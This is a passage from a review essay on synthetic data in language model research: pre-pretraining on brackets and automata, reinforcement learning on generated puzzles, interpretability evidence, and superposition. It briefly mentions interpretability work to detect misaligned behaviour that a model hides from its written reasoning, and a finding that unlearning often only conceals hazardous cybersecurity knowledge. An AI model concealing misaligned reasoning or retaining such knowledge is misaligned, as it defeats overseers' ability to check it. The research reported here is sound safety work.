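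They then changed the initialisation, the random values that a model's weights have before training. The original code drew the token embeddings from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but used 0.02 for the rest of the transformer. When the researchers used 0.02 for the embeddings too, the perplexity of the model trained only on text fell by 9.0%. With the original initialisation, pre-pretraining on automata had lowered it by 5.4%. With the new one, adding automata made no detectable difference.

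The earlier weight-scale test by Lee and colleagues could not reveal this problem because it covered only the weights kept after the automata phase, and their method replaces the embeddings.

No single initialisation is best for every model. In the architecture that Stern and colleagues used for their other experiments, the best initialisation for longer training also gives the embeddings a standard deviation of 1, but starts the output weights of every attention and MLP layer at zero. Researchers therefore need to tune the initialisation of the text-only model before they can credit synthetic data with an improvement. The reproduction is limited because Stern and colleagues neither looked for the best amount of automata data under the new initialisation nor reran the original 3-billion-parameter experiment.

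### Gains when the synthetic phase is extra

In another set of experiments, Stern and colleagues kept the amount of text fixed, added the synthetic phase, and tried three initialisations for each method. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, a 336-million-parameter model trained first on either brackets or automata reached a lower loss than the best text-only model. Synthetic data can therefore teach a model something useful for language.

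With 1 billion tokens of text, the advantage disappeared under the best initialisation but remained under the other two. A possible reason is that the best synthetic phase evidently changed the model very little. For both brackets and automata, the best learning rate found for the synthetic phase was more than 3,000 times smaller than the one for text.

Synthetic tokens can reduce the amount of text a model needs without improving the model for a fixed training budget. Suppose that a model reaches a loss of 3.000 after 1,000 million tokens of text, and that around that point each additional 10 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.001. Suppose also that 50 million synthetic tokens help as much as 40 million tokens of text, and that every token takes the same compute to train on.

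| Training plan | Synthetic tokens (millions) | Text tokens (millions) | Total (millions) | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.000 |
| Synthetic phase added | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 2.996 |
| Same loss as text only | 50 | 960 | 1,010 | 3.000 |
| Same total as text only | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 3.001 |

A researcher could correctly report that the synthetic phase lowers the loss, or that it saves 4% of the text. But a developer limited to 1,000 million tokens in total would get a slightly worse model by using it. With that limit, the phase helps only if it saves more than 50 million tokens of text.

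Leaving the synthetic tokens out of the count can't explain the saving on Marin, because Yamaguchi and colleagues used only about 1 billion of them to save at least 21 billion tokens of text. The 1.6-fold speed-up that Lee and colleagues reported already includes the synthetic tokens. If these results hold up, pre-pretraining should do better in a compute-matched comparison on the same measures, so something else must explain the disagreement.

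### Forgetting, and mixing the data instead

Stern and colleagues suspect that models lose what they learn from synthetic data. They tracked how well models predicted brackets, automata or code throughout training. Predictions improved during the first phase, then started to get worse as soon as the models switched to text. When they instead made these data 5% of every batch, the models kept getting better at predicting them. Mixing also lowered the loss on web text somewhat, but not significantly for every type of data, and they had not tuned these runs.

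A model that stops predicting brackets may still use the attention heads it developed for them, as Hu and colleagues' pruning test suggests. The decline therefore doesn't prove that the model lost anything useful for text. Stern and colleagues reply that performance on code declined too, even though code shares most of its tokens with ordinary text.

Mixing did not work well in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026), which used a different measure of success. In models with 135 and 360 million parameters, an initial phase of training on the Stack task improved later performance on questions that require several steps. Spreading the same data throughout training was much less effective, and the benefit disappeared completely when Stack training came after the text.

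### Which differences could explain the disagreement

The two larger tests differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Yamaguchi and colleagues | Stern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Average of ten benchmarks | Loss on held-out web text |
| Computation for synthetic phase | Extra | Part of a fixed budget in the main tests |
| Initialisation | One scheme | Three schemes compared, then one for the main tests |
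| Optimiser | AdamW | Mostly Muon |
| Learning rates | Same for every method at a given size | Tuned separately for each method |
| Embeddings after synthetic phase | Kept | Replaced |
| Parameters | 0.5 to 7 billion | Up to 0.88 billion |
| Text tokens | 21 to 100 billion | Up to 50 billion |
| Random seeds | One, or three for one setting | Three |

The choice of measure may matter most. Yamaguchi and colleagues do not claim a lower loss on ordinary text, and Shinnick and colleagues show that benchmark scores can rise when loss does not fall. Their Stack phase improved the score on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, by up to 3.9 points. Loss on web text barely changed in the smaller model and rose slightly in the larger one. The gains came from questions in which each step depends on the previous answer, not from those that compare separate facts. When they replaced the stack with a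 queue, which removes the oldest item first, the loss was again similar, but the models answered the questions worse than models with no synthetic phase.

Stern and colleagues ran benchmarks, including six of the ten that Yamaguchi and colleagues used. But their average scores at the largest scale varied by almost 0.01 between seeds, so they could easily have missed a gain of about one percentage point with three runs.

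Initialisation is another serious candidate. Yamaguchi and colleagues used one scheme throughout, and if it was unsuitable, the synthetic phase could have helped by correcting it. Their control is some evidence against this, because 500 steps of training on text should also have improved badly scaled weights but helped little, though only a direct test can settle the question.

The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights, seems less likely to be the whole explanation, because Shinnick and colleagues used Muon and still found benefits for question answering. Scale could matter, since the longest 3-billion-parameter runs used roughly seven times the computation of the largest run by Stern and colleagues. But the benchmark gains also appeared at 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, so the disagreement does not depend on very large models.

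Chance is a poor explanation for the Marin result, because the benchmark gain at 3 billion parameters was between 1.7 and 1.9 points with all three seeds. Riazhskykh and colleagues had found much larger differences between seeds in their bracket experiments, but they used batches of 32 sequences, compared with 512 on Marin, and larger batches make each update less noisy. Their gains were smaller on average with the Gemma tokenizer, which splits the number representing each bracket into separate digits. They also tested more than 20 properties of the natural languages, including sentence length, and found almost no relation to the gains.

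### Noisy text

Synthetic data may be more useful when the pretraining text is noisy. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) generated sequences with 1,000 small, untrained recurrent networks with random weights. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 65 million tokens of these sequences, then on web text in which they had replaced up to 15% of the sequences with random tokens.

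At the highest noise level, the model needed 49% less text to match the final loss of a model without the synthetic phase. The reduction is about 45% if the synthetic tokens are counted. An equally long first phase of clean web text helped only slightly.

In smaller models, the advantage grew with the amount of noise. It also appeared on naturally noisy web pages, where the brackets had little effect. At the start of training on text, models that had gone through the synthetic phase attended more from one random token to another than untrained models did, so they were not yet ignoring noise. This attention fell during training on text, while it rose in models without the synthetic phase.

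These results share a weakness with the earlier ones. The model saw fewer than two tokens of text per parameter, and Guo and colleagues did not vary the initialisation. Stern and colleagues did not test noisy text or data from recurrent networks, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

### An experiment that could decide

The next step that takes the least compute is to measure the loss of each pair of models on held-out text. This requires no training, because Yamaguchi and colleagues have released their models. If the bracket models score higher on benchmarks without having a lower loss, the choice of measure explains much of the disagreement.

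A new experiment could then train 1-billion-parameter models on Marin, where Yamaguchi and colleagues found a gain of 2 points at that size. It would compare pre-pretraining on brackets with training on text alone, using several initialisations, both optimisers and separately tuned learning rates. To match the computation the other models spend on brackets, the text-only models would train on additional text within a single uninterrupted run. Stern and colleagues found that restarting the optimiser between two phases of text worsens the final loss, which puts the usual text control at a disadvantage.

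The researchers would need to report both loss and benchmark scores, with enough seeds to detect a one-point difference. If the benchmark gain disappeared under the best initialisation, the synthetic phase would mainly have been compensating for poor starting values. If the gain remained with the same total computation, developers would have a reason to pre-pretrain on brackets even if the loss did not improve.

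## Generated puzzles in reinforcement learning

Models train on generated puzzles after they have learned from text, whereas the artificial data used in pre-pretraining comes before the text. The model tries to solve the puzzles, a program checks its answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model never sees a worked solution, so it has to find reasoning that leads to the right answer. A short program would solve most of these puzzles faster and more reliably, but developers use them because they hope the practice will also improve the model's mathematics, code and other reasoning.

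### One puzzle from generator to reward

In Countdown, a popular puzzle, the model must combine a few numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target, using each number only once. A program can generate a puzzle by choosing some numbers, combining them at random and using the result as the target. More numbers make the puzzle harder. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on puzzles with three or four numbers. One puzzle has the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28.

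The trained model writes out 40 − 14 − 20, 40 − 14 + 20, 40 + 14 − 20 and 40 + 14 + 20, and marks each one "not 28". It then finds that 40 × 14 / 20 = 560 / 20 = 28, writes "this works" and submits (40 × 14) / 20 as its answer. A checker only has to confirm that the expression uses the given numbers properly and equals 28. It needs no stored solution and does not evaluate the reasoning.

The model earns one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Other projects combine the two differently. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for accuracy and 0.2 for format, while *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point if both are right and 0 otherwise.

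To turn rewards into changes to the weights, most of these projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model attempts each puzzle several times, and attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, gets the score

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. The difficulty setting therefore matters a great deal, because the model learns only from puzzles that it sometimes solves.

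### Gains on puzzles and gains elsewhere

Reasoning Gym contains over 100 task generators with answer checkers, covering algebra, algorithms, logic, games and other areas. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several tasks from one area at a time. They report that rewards, which include points for format, rose on the practised tasks. On an unpractised task from the same area, accuracy rose by between 2.0 and 11.7 percentage points. For games, it rose from 0% to 3.3%, a gain of fewer than two puzzles in a test set of 50. Some gains across areas were larger. For example, training on algorithmic tasks raised algebra accuracy from 23.8% to 52.9%. However, training on games slightly lowered accuracy on abstract visual patterns.

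Two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, were trained on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry, then tested on outside benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen improved from 48.5% to 58.2%, but Llama only from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, both gained 0.5 points, which is less than the standard error. Qwen's improvement on MATH was the only clear gain on these benchmarks.

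SynLogic has 35 types of logic task, including Sudoku and ciphers. Liu and colleagues capped the difficulty at the hardest level where either DeepSeek R1 or o3-mini, two strong reasoning models, could solve a puzzle within ten attempts. They trained two Qwen2.5 base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They used only 27 task types for the smaller model because it never solved a puzzle from the other eight. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes Qwen's instruction-tuned models for comparison.

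| Test | 7B base | 7B after puzzles | 7B Instruct | 32B base | 32B after puzzles | 32B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New puzzles of the practised types | 2.8 | 44.4 | 9.0 | 1.6 | 52.9 | 12.0 |
| KOR-Bench (logic) | 11.6 | 48.1 | 38.6 | 10.9 | 62.2 | 54.7 |
| BBEH (hard reasoning) | 3.8 | 8.0 | 12.4 | 3.3 | 25.5 | 17.5 |
| MATH 500 | 64.6 | 71.8 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 82.0 | 82.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.3 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 19.6 | 10.0 |

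The gains on practised puzzles are the easiest to interpret. KOR-Bench and BBEH share some task types with SynLogic, though no identical puzzles, so the mathematics tests are better evidence of transfer. Even on those tests, comparison with a base model overstates the benefit of puzzle training, because a base model often loses points for not answering in the expected way, and almost any training on questions would help with that. On MATH 500, both puzzle-trained models score below the instruction-tuned ones. The AIME results are more impressive, but that test has only 30 problems.

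*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the three collections, with 400 generators. Its main addition is difficulty that adapts to the model. In a sorting task, for example, the model starts with the shortest lists, and whenever it gets at least 90% of the hardest current level right, the program adds a level with longer lists. The program also drops the easiest levels once the range becomes too wide. When difficulty was fixed, the puzzles either became too easy or included too many that the model couldn't solve. Adaptive difficulty led to higher accuracy both on the practised task and on 50 types of puzzle kept out of training. Training on more types of puzzle also improved results on those 50.

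Their outside test is harder to pass than SynLogic's because they started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, whose developers had already trained it with reinforcement learning for more than 20,000 GPU hours, until it hardly improved any further. Training on all 400 types of puzzle raised its average on six benchmarks of mathematics, code and logic by 3.37 points, while continuing the original training raised it by 0.49 points with more than three times the computation. Formatting is unlikely to explain much of this gain, since the model had already been trained extensively to give checkable answers. But the model is very small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the result may not carry over to large ones.

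Writing hundreds of generators by hand takes a lot of expert work. *ReSyn* (2026) uses a language model to write them, and finds that more types of puzzle help even when the total number of puzzles stays the same. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) chains existing generators so that the answer to one puzzle becomes part of the next. *Reasoning Core* (2026) mainly uses generators to produce material for ordinary training on correct answers, though its checkers could also provide rewards.

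### New skills or more reliable old ones

A model may score higher after reinforcement learning because it learned something new, or only because it more often finds solutions it could already find occasionally. Researchers test which happened with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Earlier work had found that trained models' advantage over their starting models shrinks as *k* grows, which suggests that training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable.

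In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that this depends on the problems. To control what the model knew, they wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. If one function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, applying them in that order turns "tihess" into "tihes" and then "sehit". A problem's level is the number of nested functions, so this one is Level 2.

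The training had two stages:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saw the code of single functions and worked out their results. The researchers kept its correct solutions, removed the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on what was left. It then had to remember what each function does.

2. The model practised with only the function names visible, using some of the functions. The researchers kept the others for testing, so every test problem combined functions that the model had learned individually but never practised in the second stage.

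The table gives approximate accuracy on the test problems for three versions of the second stage.

| Second stage | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on Level 1 | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct Level 2 solutions | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on Level 2 | 64% | 27% |

Practice with two functions helped the model handle three, and accuracy at Level 4 also rose from 1% to about 15%. Neither practising single functions nor fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same kind of problem was enough. At Level 5, the trained model's advantage over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. If training had only made existing solutions more frequent, the gap should have shrunk as the number of attempts increased.

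The benefit also transferred to Countdown. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown through fine-tuning solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on strings alone, including Level 2 problems, it solved 35%. A model that had the string training but not the Countdown basics failed completely.

Other experiments with artificial problems also indicate that a model needs practice at combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) generated mathematics problems and trained models on two skills separately. Accuracy on each skill was often above 69%, but the models rarely solved problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks improves the individual skills, but practice on individual skills only weakly improves performance on combined tasks. *From Reasoning Traces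 to Reusable Modules* (2026) reused 24 of the string functions and again found that reinforcement learning helps models with problems of different depths.

*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' result. Its tasks are chains of calculations in a finite field, such as arithmetic modulo a prime, where each result feeds into the next step. Even though the model could do each part, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped only if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two.

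A shortage of rewards may explain the difference. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% when models went straight to reinforcement learning. When models first had supervised practice on combined problems, accuracy was already about 40%, and reinforcement learning raised it to about 50%. Yuan and colleagues started with problems using only two functions, many of which their model could already solve given enough attempts, so reinforcement learning had some successes to reward. The model became reliable on these problems and then extended that ability to depths where it had almost always failed. Whether this counts as a new skill depends partly on the definition, but the model did more than choose among solutions it would have found anyway.

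Llama may also have already learned to compose functions during pretraining, since the contents of its pretraining text are unknown but probably included code with nested functions. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this problem by pretraining a transformer only on chains of simple symbol replacements. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with many more attempts.

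Developers can apply the same idea to real problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems in pairs, so that a model needs the first answer to solve the second. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after training with pairs and 40.3% after training without them. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

### Explaining behaviour without opening the model

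These controlled studies aim to understand training, but most look only at what the model writes. Yuan and colleagues had another language model sort the errors on Level 3 problems. Before reinforcement learning on Level 2, more than half of the responses ignored the nesting. Afterwards none did, and 55% followed the nesting correctly but got the result of a single function wrong. The error analysis explains why accuracy rose, but it does not identify any component of the model that keeps track of the nesting.

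In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) drew each Countdown answer as a tree, with a branch for each part of the calculation. Models learned balanced expressions such as (*a* + *b*) × (*c* − *d*) before deeply nested ones, and continued to struggle when most of the operations were on the right, as in *a* − (*b* / (*c* + *d*)). This shows which combinations are hard for a model, but not what happens in its activations, so a study like this can improve understanding of training without revealing an internal mechanism.

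### What changes inside

Lee and colleagues studied the internals of their Countdown model to find out how it checks its own attempts. In most layers, a linear probe on the activations just before the model writes "this works" or "not 28" predicted which would follow with over 90% accuracy. They then found that 33 of the model's 576 attention heads attend to the target number when the model has found a correct solution. Disabling as few as three of these heads stopped the model from recognising correct solutions.

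Other small sets of heads had the same effect, so Lee and colleagues describe the three as part of a circuit that may be larger. They found similar components in the base model, before any reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning, like fine-tuning, often builds on abilities the model already has. However, the experiment concerns only checking, which is unusually easy in Countdown because the prompt gives the target.

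Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked internal changes throughout training, but on mathematics problems instead of generated puzzles. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from 13 stages of the same model's training, so that each feature meant the same thing at every stage. The changes were small and mostly in the last layers. The features that grew strongest responded to arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps.

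Most of the early improvement was in formatting. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Adding the strengthened features to the original model's activations raised the share of correct answers in the required format to 19.2% without any training. This is a good reason for caution about gains over base models, including those on SynLogic.

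Training for another 2,000 steps did improve the reasoning, raising accuracy on answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues identified features the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, but adding them to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. They also designed a synthetic benchmark to test whether reinforcement learning can create entirely new features, but they report no results from it. Yuan and colleagues' string functions would suit such a test, because the correct intermediate string is known for every problem.

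## How research for understanding differs from research for capability

Research for understanding produces an explanation, while research for capability produces a better model. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which a line of code can do without mistakes, because they wanted to find out how the transformer would work. Zeng and colleagues used 400 kinds of puzzle to improve a model. Neither group needed the answers to its tasks. Most other differences between the two kinds of research follow from this difference in what they produce.

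| | Research for understanding | Research for capability |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers produce | An account of how a model works or how training shaped it | A better model, or the data, training method or architecture to build one |
| Why they choose a task | They know its rule and can analyse a model that follows it | They can generate it cheaply and hope that practice helps elsewhere |
| What counts as success | The account predicts what happens when they change activations, weights or inputs | The model does better on real tasks for the same total cost |
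| Controls | Untrained networks, arbitrary labels, random components | Well-tuned models without the synthetic data, equal computation, several random seeds |
| What a failure teaches | Often, that they looked for the wrong quantity | Little, until they have ruled out bad settings |
| What must carry over to large models | Nothing, if the claim concerns only the small model | The gain itself |

A mechanism study can succeed even if the model it examines has no practical use, because its claim may be only about that model. A training method can succeed without anyone knowing why it works. If training on generated puzzles raises a model's math scores, a developer can use the puzzles without knowing which attention heads changed.

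Without an explanation for a gain, however, it is hard to predict when it will last. The advantage of automata data in one 400-million-parameter model disappeared when Stern and colleagues changed the initial scale of the embeddings. If researchers had known how the automata data helped, they might have found that weakness earlier.

The two kinds of research need different controls because they are prone to different mistakes. When researchers use a probe to decode the state of a board game from a model's activations, they have to show that the probe did not compute that state itself. Claims that a training method improves performance require evidence that the comparison model was adequately tuned and had enough compute.

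Failures are also easier to learn from in small explanatory studies. When linear probes could not find black and white discs in Othello-GPT, the search for a reason led to the discovery that the model represented discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. By contrast, the cause remained unclear when the Set task lowered benchmark scores in Yamaguchi and colleagues' models, and each further attempt required pretraining another language model.

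The studies of invented biographies and string functions fall between the two kinds of research. The researchers in both wanted to understand training, but they mostly measured what the models could do afterwards. They explained a behaviour by the data that produced it, which is often easier for a developer to use than an explanation based on a circuit.

### Influence in both directions

Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies led to advice about rewriting documents, and Allen-Zhu's other synthetic tasks led to Canon layers. Wen and colleagues turned their proof about brackets into a training penalty that improved accuracy on long strings. Researchers have also begun to use interpretability tools during training. In *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire describe an early method that combines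 probes with reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations.

A training gain can also lead researchers to run tests that aren't needed to measure the gain but may help explain it. Hu and colleagues found that training on brackets helped a model with text, then tested whether the model reused its attention heads for text. Jiang and colleagues transferred selected layers, and Lee and colleagues counted heads resembling induction heads.

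Explaining how a model works does not always provide a way to improve it. Induction heads matter for recall, but when Sabry and Belz added exercises that made these heads more active, their models hardly improved. Removing a component can show that a model needs it, but not that the model would benefit from more of it.

### Ranking the evidence

The cases offer four grades of evidence about a model's internals. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest.

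| Evidence | Examples | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A decodable property | Belief states in the Mess3 model; employers in the biography models | Whether the model uses it |
| A located component | Attention layers transferred after training on Set; heads reused from brackets for text | What the component computes |
| A causal role | The board in Othello-GPT; function-vector heads; heads that check Countdown answers | How the model computes the quantity or combines it with others |
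| A full algorithm | Addition modulo 113 | Whether other networks use it |

Most research on training gains reports only the model's scores, which don't show how the model works internally. The best pre-pretraining work reaches the second grade. The explanation of how Llama adds months falls between the last two grades, because Feucht and colleagues found the neurons that compute the sum and described their periods, but did not explain how the model converts 14 into February.

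Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a similar ranking with three rungs, borrowed from the study of causality. They illustrate it with a language model's refusal to answer harmful requests:

1. An association means that some activations predict whether the model refuses.
2. An intervention means that changing those activations changes how often it refuses on the prompts tested.
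3. A counterfactual concerns one case, such as a harmful request that the model answered, and what change to the activations would have made it refuse that request.

Evidence for one claim about a mechanism does not justify a stronger one. For example, a successful patch shows that changing certain components is enough to change the output, but not that the model needs those components, because others might do the same job.

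In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, though the findings themselves were not necessarily wrong. The researchers graded verbs such as "encodes" by their usual causal meaning, and some authors may use them more loosely.

They consider claims on the third rung largely unverifiable without "controlled supervision". Compiled transformers come close to providing this supervision, because a researcher can change any variable in the source program, run it, and see what the output should be. Researchers have no such reference program for an ordinary language model.

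Even at the highest grade, the strength of an explanation depends on how completely it fits, as the dispute over networks trained on rearrangements showed. An explanation that only partly meets the fourth grade can be less secure than a well-tested claim about a causal role.

How far up the ranking researchers need to go depends on their goal. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from the long-term aim of fully decomposing models towards work that could help safety within about 18 months. That work includes detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning. A detector can be useful for this even if it reads a property that the model never uses.

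When research for understanding is judged by whether it does a job better than the alternatives, it starts to resemble research for capability. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), single neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Joshi and colleagues object that a tool that works on test prompts may fail on new ones if nobody knows what it detects.

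### The dispute over toy settings

Critics of toy settings worry that researchers choose problems because they are easy to interpret. This is usually called the streetlight effect, after the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Joshi and colleagues use the term for a related risk, that researchers who define interpretability by the patterns people find natural may miss other structure that affects a model's behaviour.

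Researchers can select for cases that are easy to explain even within one task. Most of the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained on modular addition did not arrange the numbers in clear circles, so the best-known explanation, which relies on those circles, covers only the tidier models on a task that was already simple.

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) use synthetic data themselves in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, but make the narrower criticism that many synthetic datasets are flat sequences without the nested structure of language. A mechanism might then be missing from a toy model only because the training data lacked the structure that would lead it to form.

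The main argument for using synthetic tasks to understand models is that researchers can check an explanation only where they know the answer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that nobody has a list of the true features of an ordinary model, whereas researchers choose the features in a toy model. If a method fails on a network whose algorithm is known, the method is probably at fault, but if it fails on a language model, the model may have no tidy structure to find.

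Both arguments can be right, because they concern different uses of toy models. Researchers can use a toy model to expose a bad method or to show that a mechanism is possible, but they have to examine the large model itself to learn whether it uses that mechanism.

Some results have carried over better than others when researchers have checked. Llama has periodic neurons like those in the small addition model, but uses them for ordinary base-10 sums. Shone and Dunlap found a closer match for Jain and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning often hides an ability instead of removing it. They examined published models that had been through "unlearning", training intended to make them forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

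### Superposition as a test

Superposition is a useful test case for the dispute because a toy model shaped how researchers approached large ones. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, which are the separate numbers in a layer's activations. Researchers had already proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and car fronts. Elhage and colleagues then showed that superposition does occur in small trained networks.

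Their toy model compresses a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* and tries to recover it:

*h* = *Wx*, and then *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

*W* is a table of learned weights, *W*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, *b* is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is zero with a chosen probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Some features count more than others in the loss.

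The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose the model gives the features opposite directions, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and sets both offsets to zero. It then returns *h* as the first feature and −*h* as the second, with negative values replaced by zero.

| Features | *h* | Recovered features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 |
| 0 and 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0 |

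The model fails only when both features are active. If each is independently active 10% of the time, both are active for 1% of inputs, so storing two features in one dimension adds little error on average. Without the ReLU, the model would output 0.8 and −0.8 for the first row.

Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off in trained models. With 20 features, five dimensions and no zeros in the data, a model kept only the five most important features. As they made the features rarer, the model stored more of them, at first in opposite pairs like the one above. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five. Other models could also compute with features in superposition. One learned to calculate absolute values for more features than it had neurons, although the straightforward method takes two neurons per feature.

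Superposition can also make features hard to read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, compares two ways of recovering them in theoretical models. A single linear map that works for every combination of active features needs a layer whose width is nearly the square of the number active at once. A method that searches for an explanation with few active features can work with a width proportional to that number. A linear probe may therefore miss features that the second method could recover.

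Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks, but were much less sure about the geometric patterns and the course of training. Many researchers nevertheless stopped studying neurons directly and trained sparse autoencoders to separate the features.

### The case for cleaner neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for its best-known examples. Cammarata had helped find one of them in the image classifier InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to be spread across a set of dog neurons. On re-examination, no later part of the network used that combination of neurons, so it was not a hidden way of storing the car feature.

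Work on capability made one model, InceptionV1, easier to understand without anyone intending it. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. After retraining the model at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural features that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn, Cammarata could interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer.

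Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. The basic toy model could not have shown this, because its features are independent random numbers. Unlike in real data, no broader concept includes two of them.

For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% have two related jobs. These figures depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

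*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tested whether descriptions of neurons could predict their activity. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among one model's expert neurons, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

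Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it promotes the token "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is the Gospel of John. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases sampled.

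A model whose neurons each represent one feature can still have superposition elsewhere. Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer, but they write to a residual stream with only 512 dimensions. Even if every neuron perfectly represented a separate feature, the features would have to share dimensions in the residual stream. The new findings count much more against the claim that superposition is the usual reason neurons are hard to interpret than against the toy model's definition of superposition.

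Researchers also disagree about how well the findings generalise. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models must keep to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation of one prediction may therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

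Tigges and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few blocks of specialised neurons. Elhage and colleagues had predicted less superposition in such models. In two other such models, inneratom-ai found that much of the apparent selectivity came from how the router sorted tokens. Cammarata reports roughly similar results for models with and without experts, so this may not be the whole explanation.

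testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, compares the claims with interpretability's original aims, which included anticipating harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. A neuron's description can predict its activity on ordinary text without predicting what the whole model will do in an unfamiliar situation. The bracket models that followed a different rule on new strings are a small example of that gap.

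### Generated data with a hierarchy

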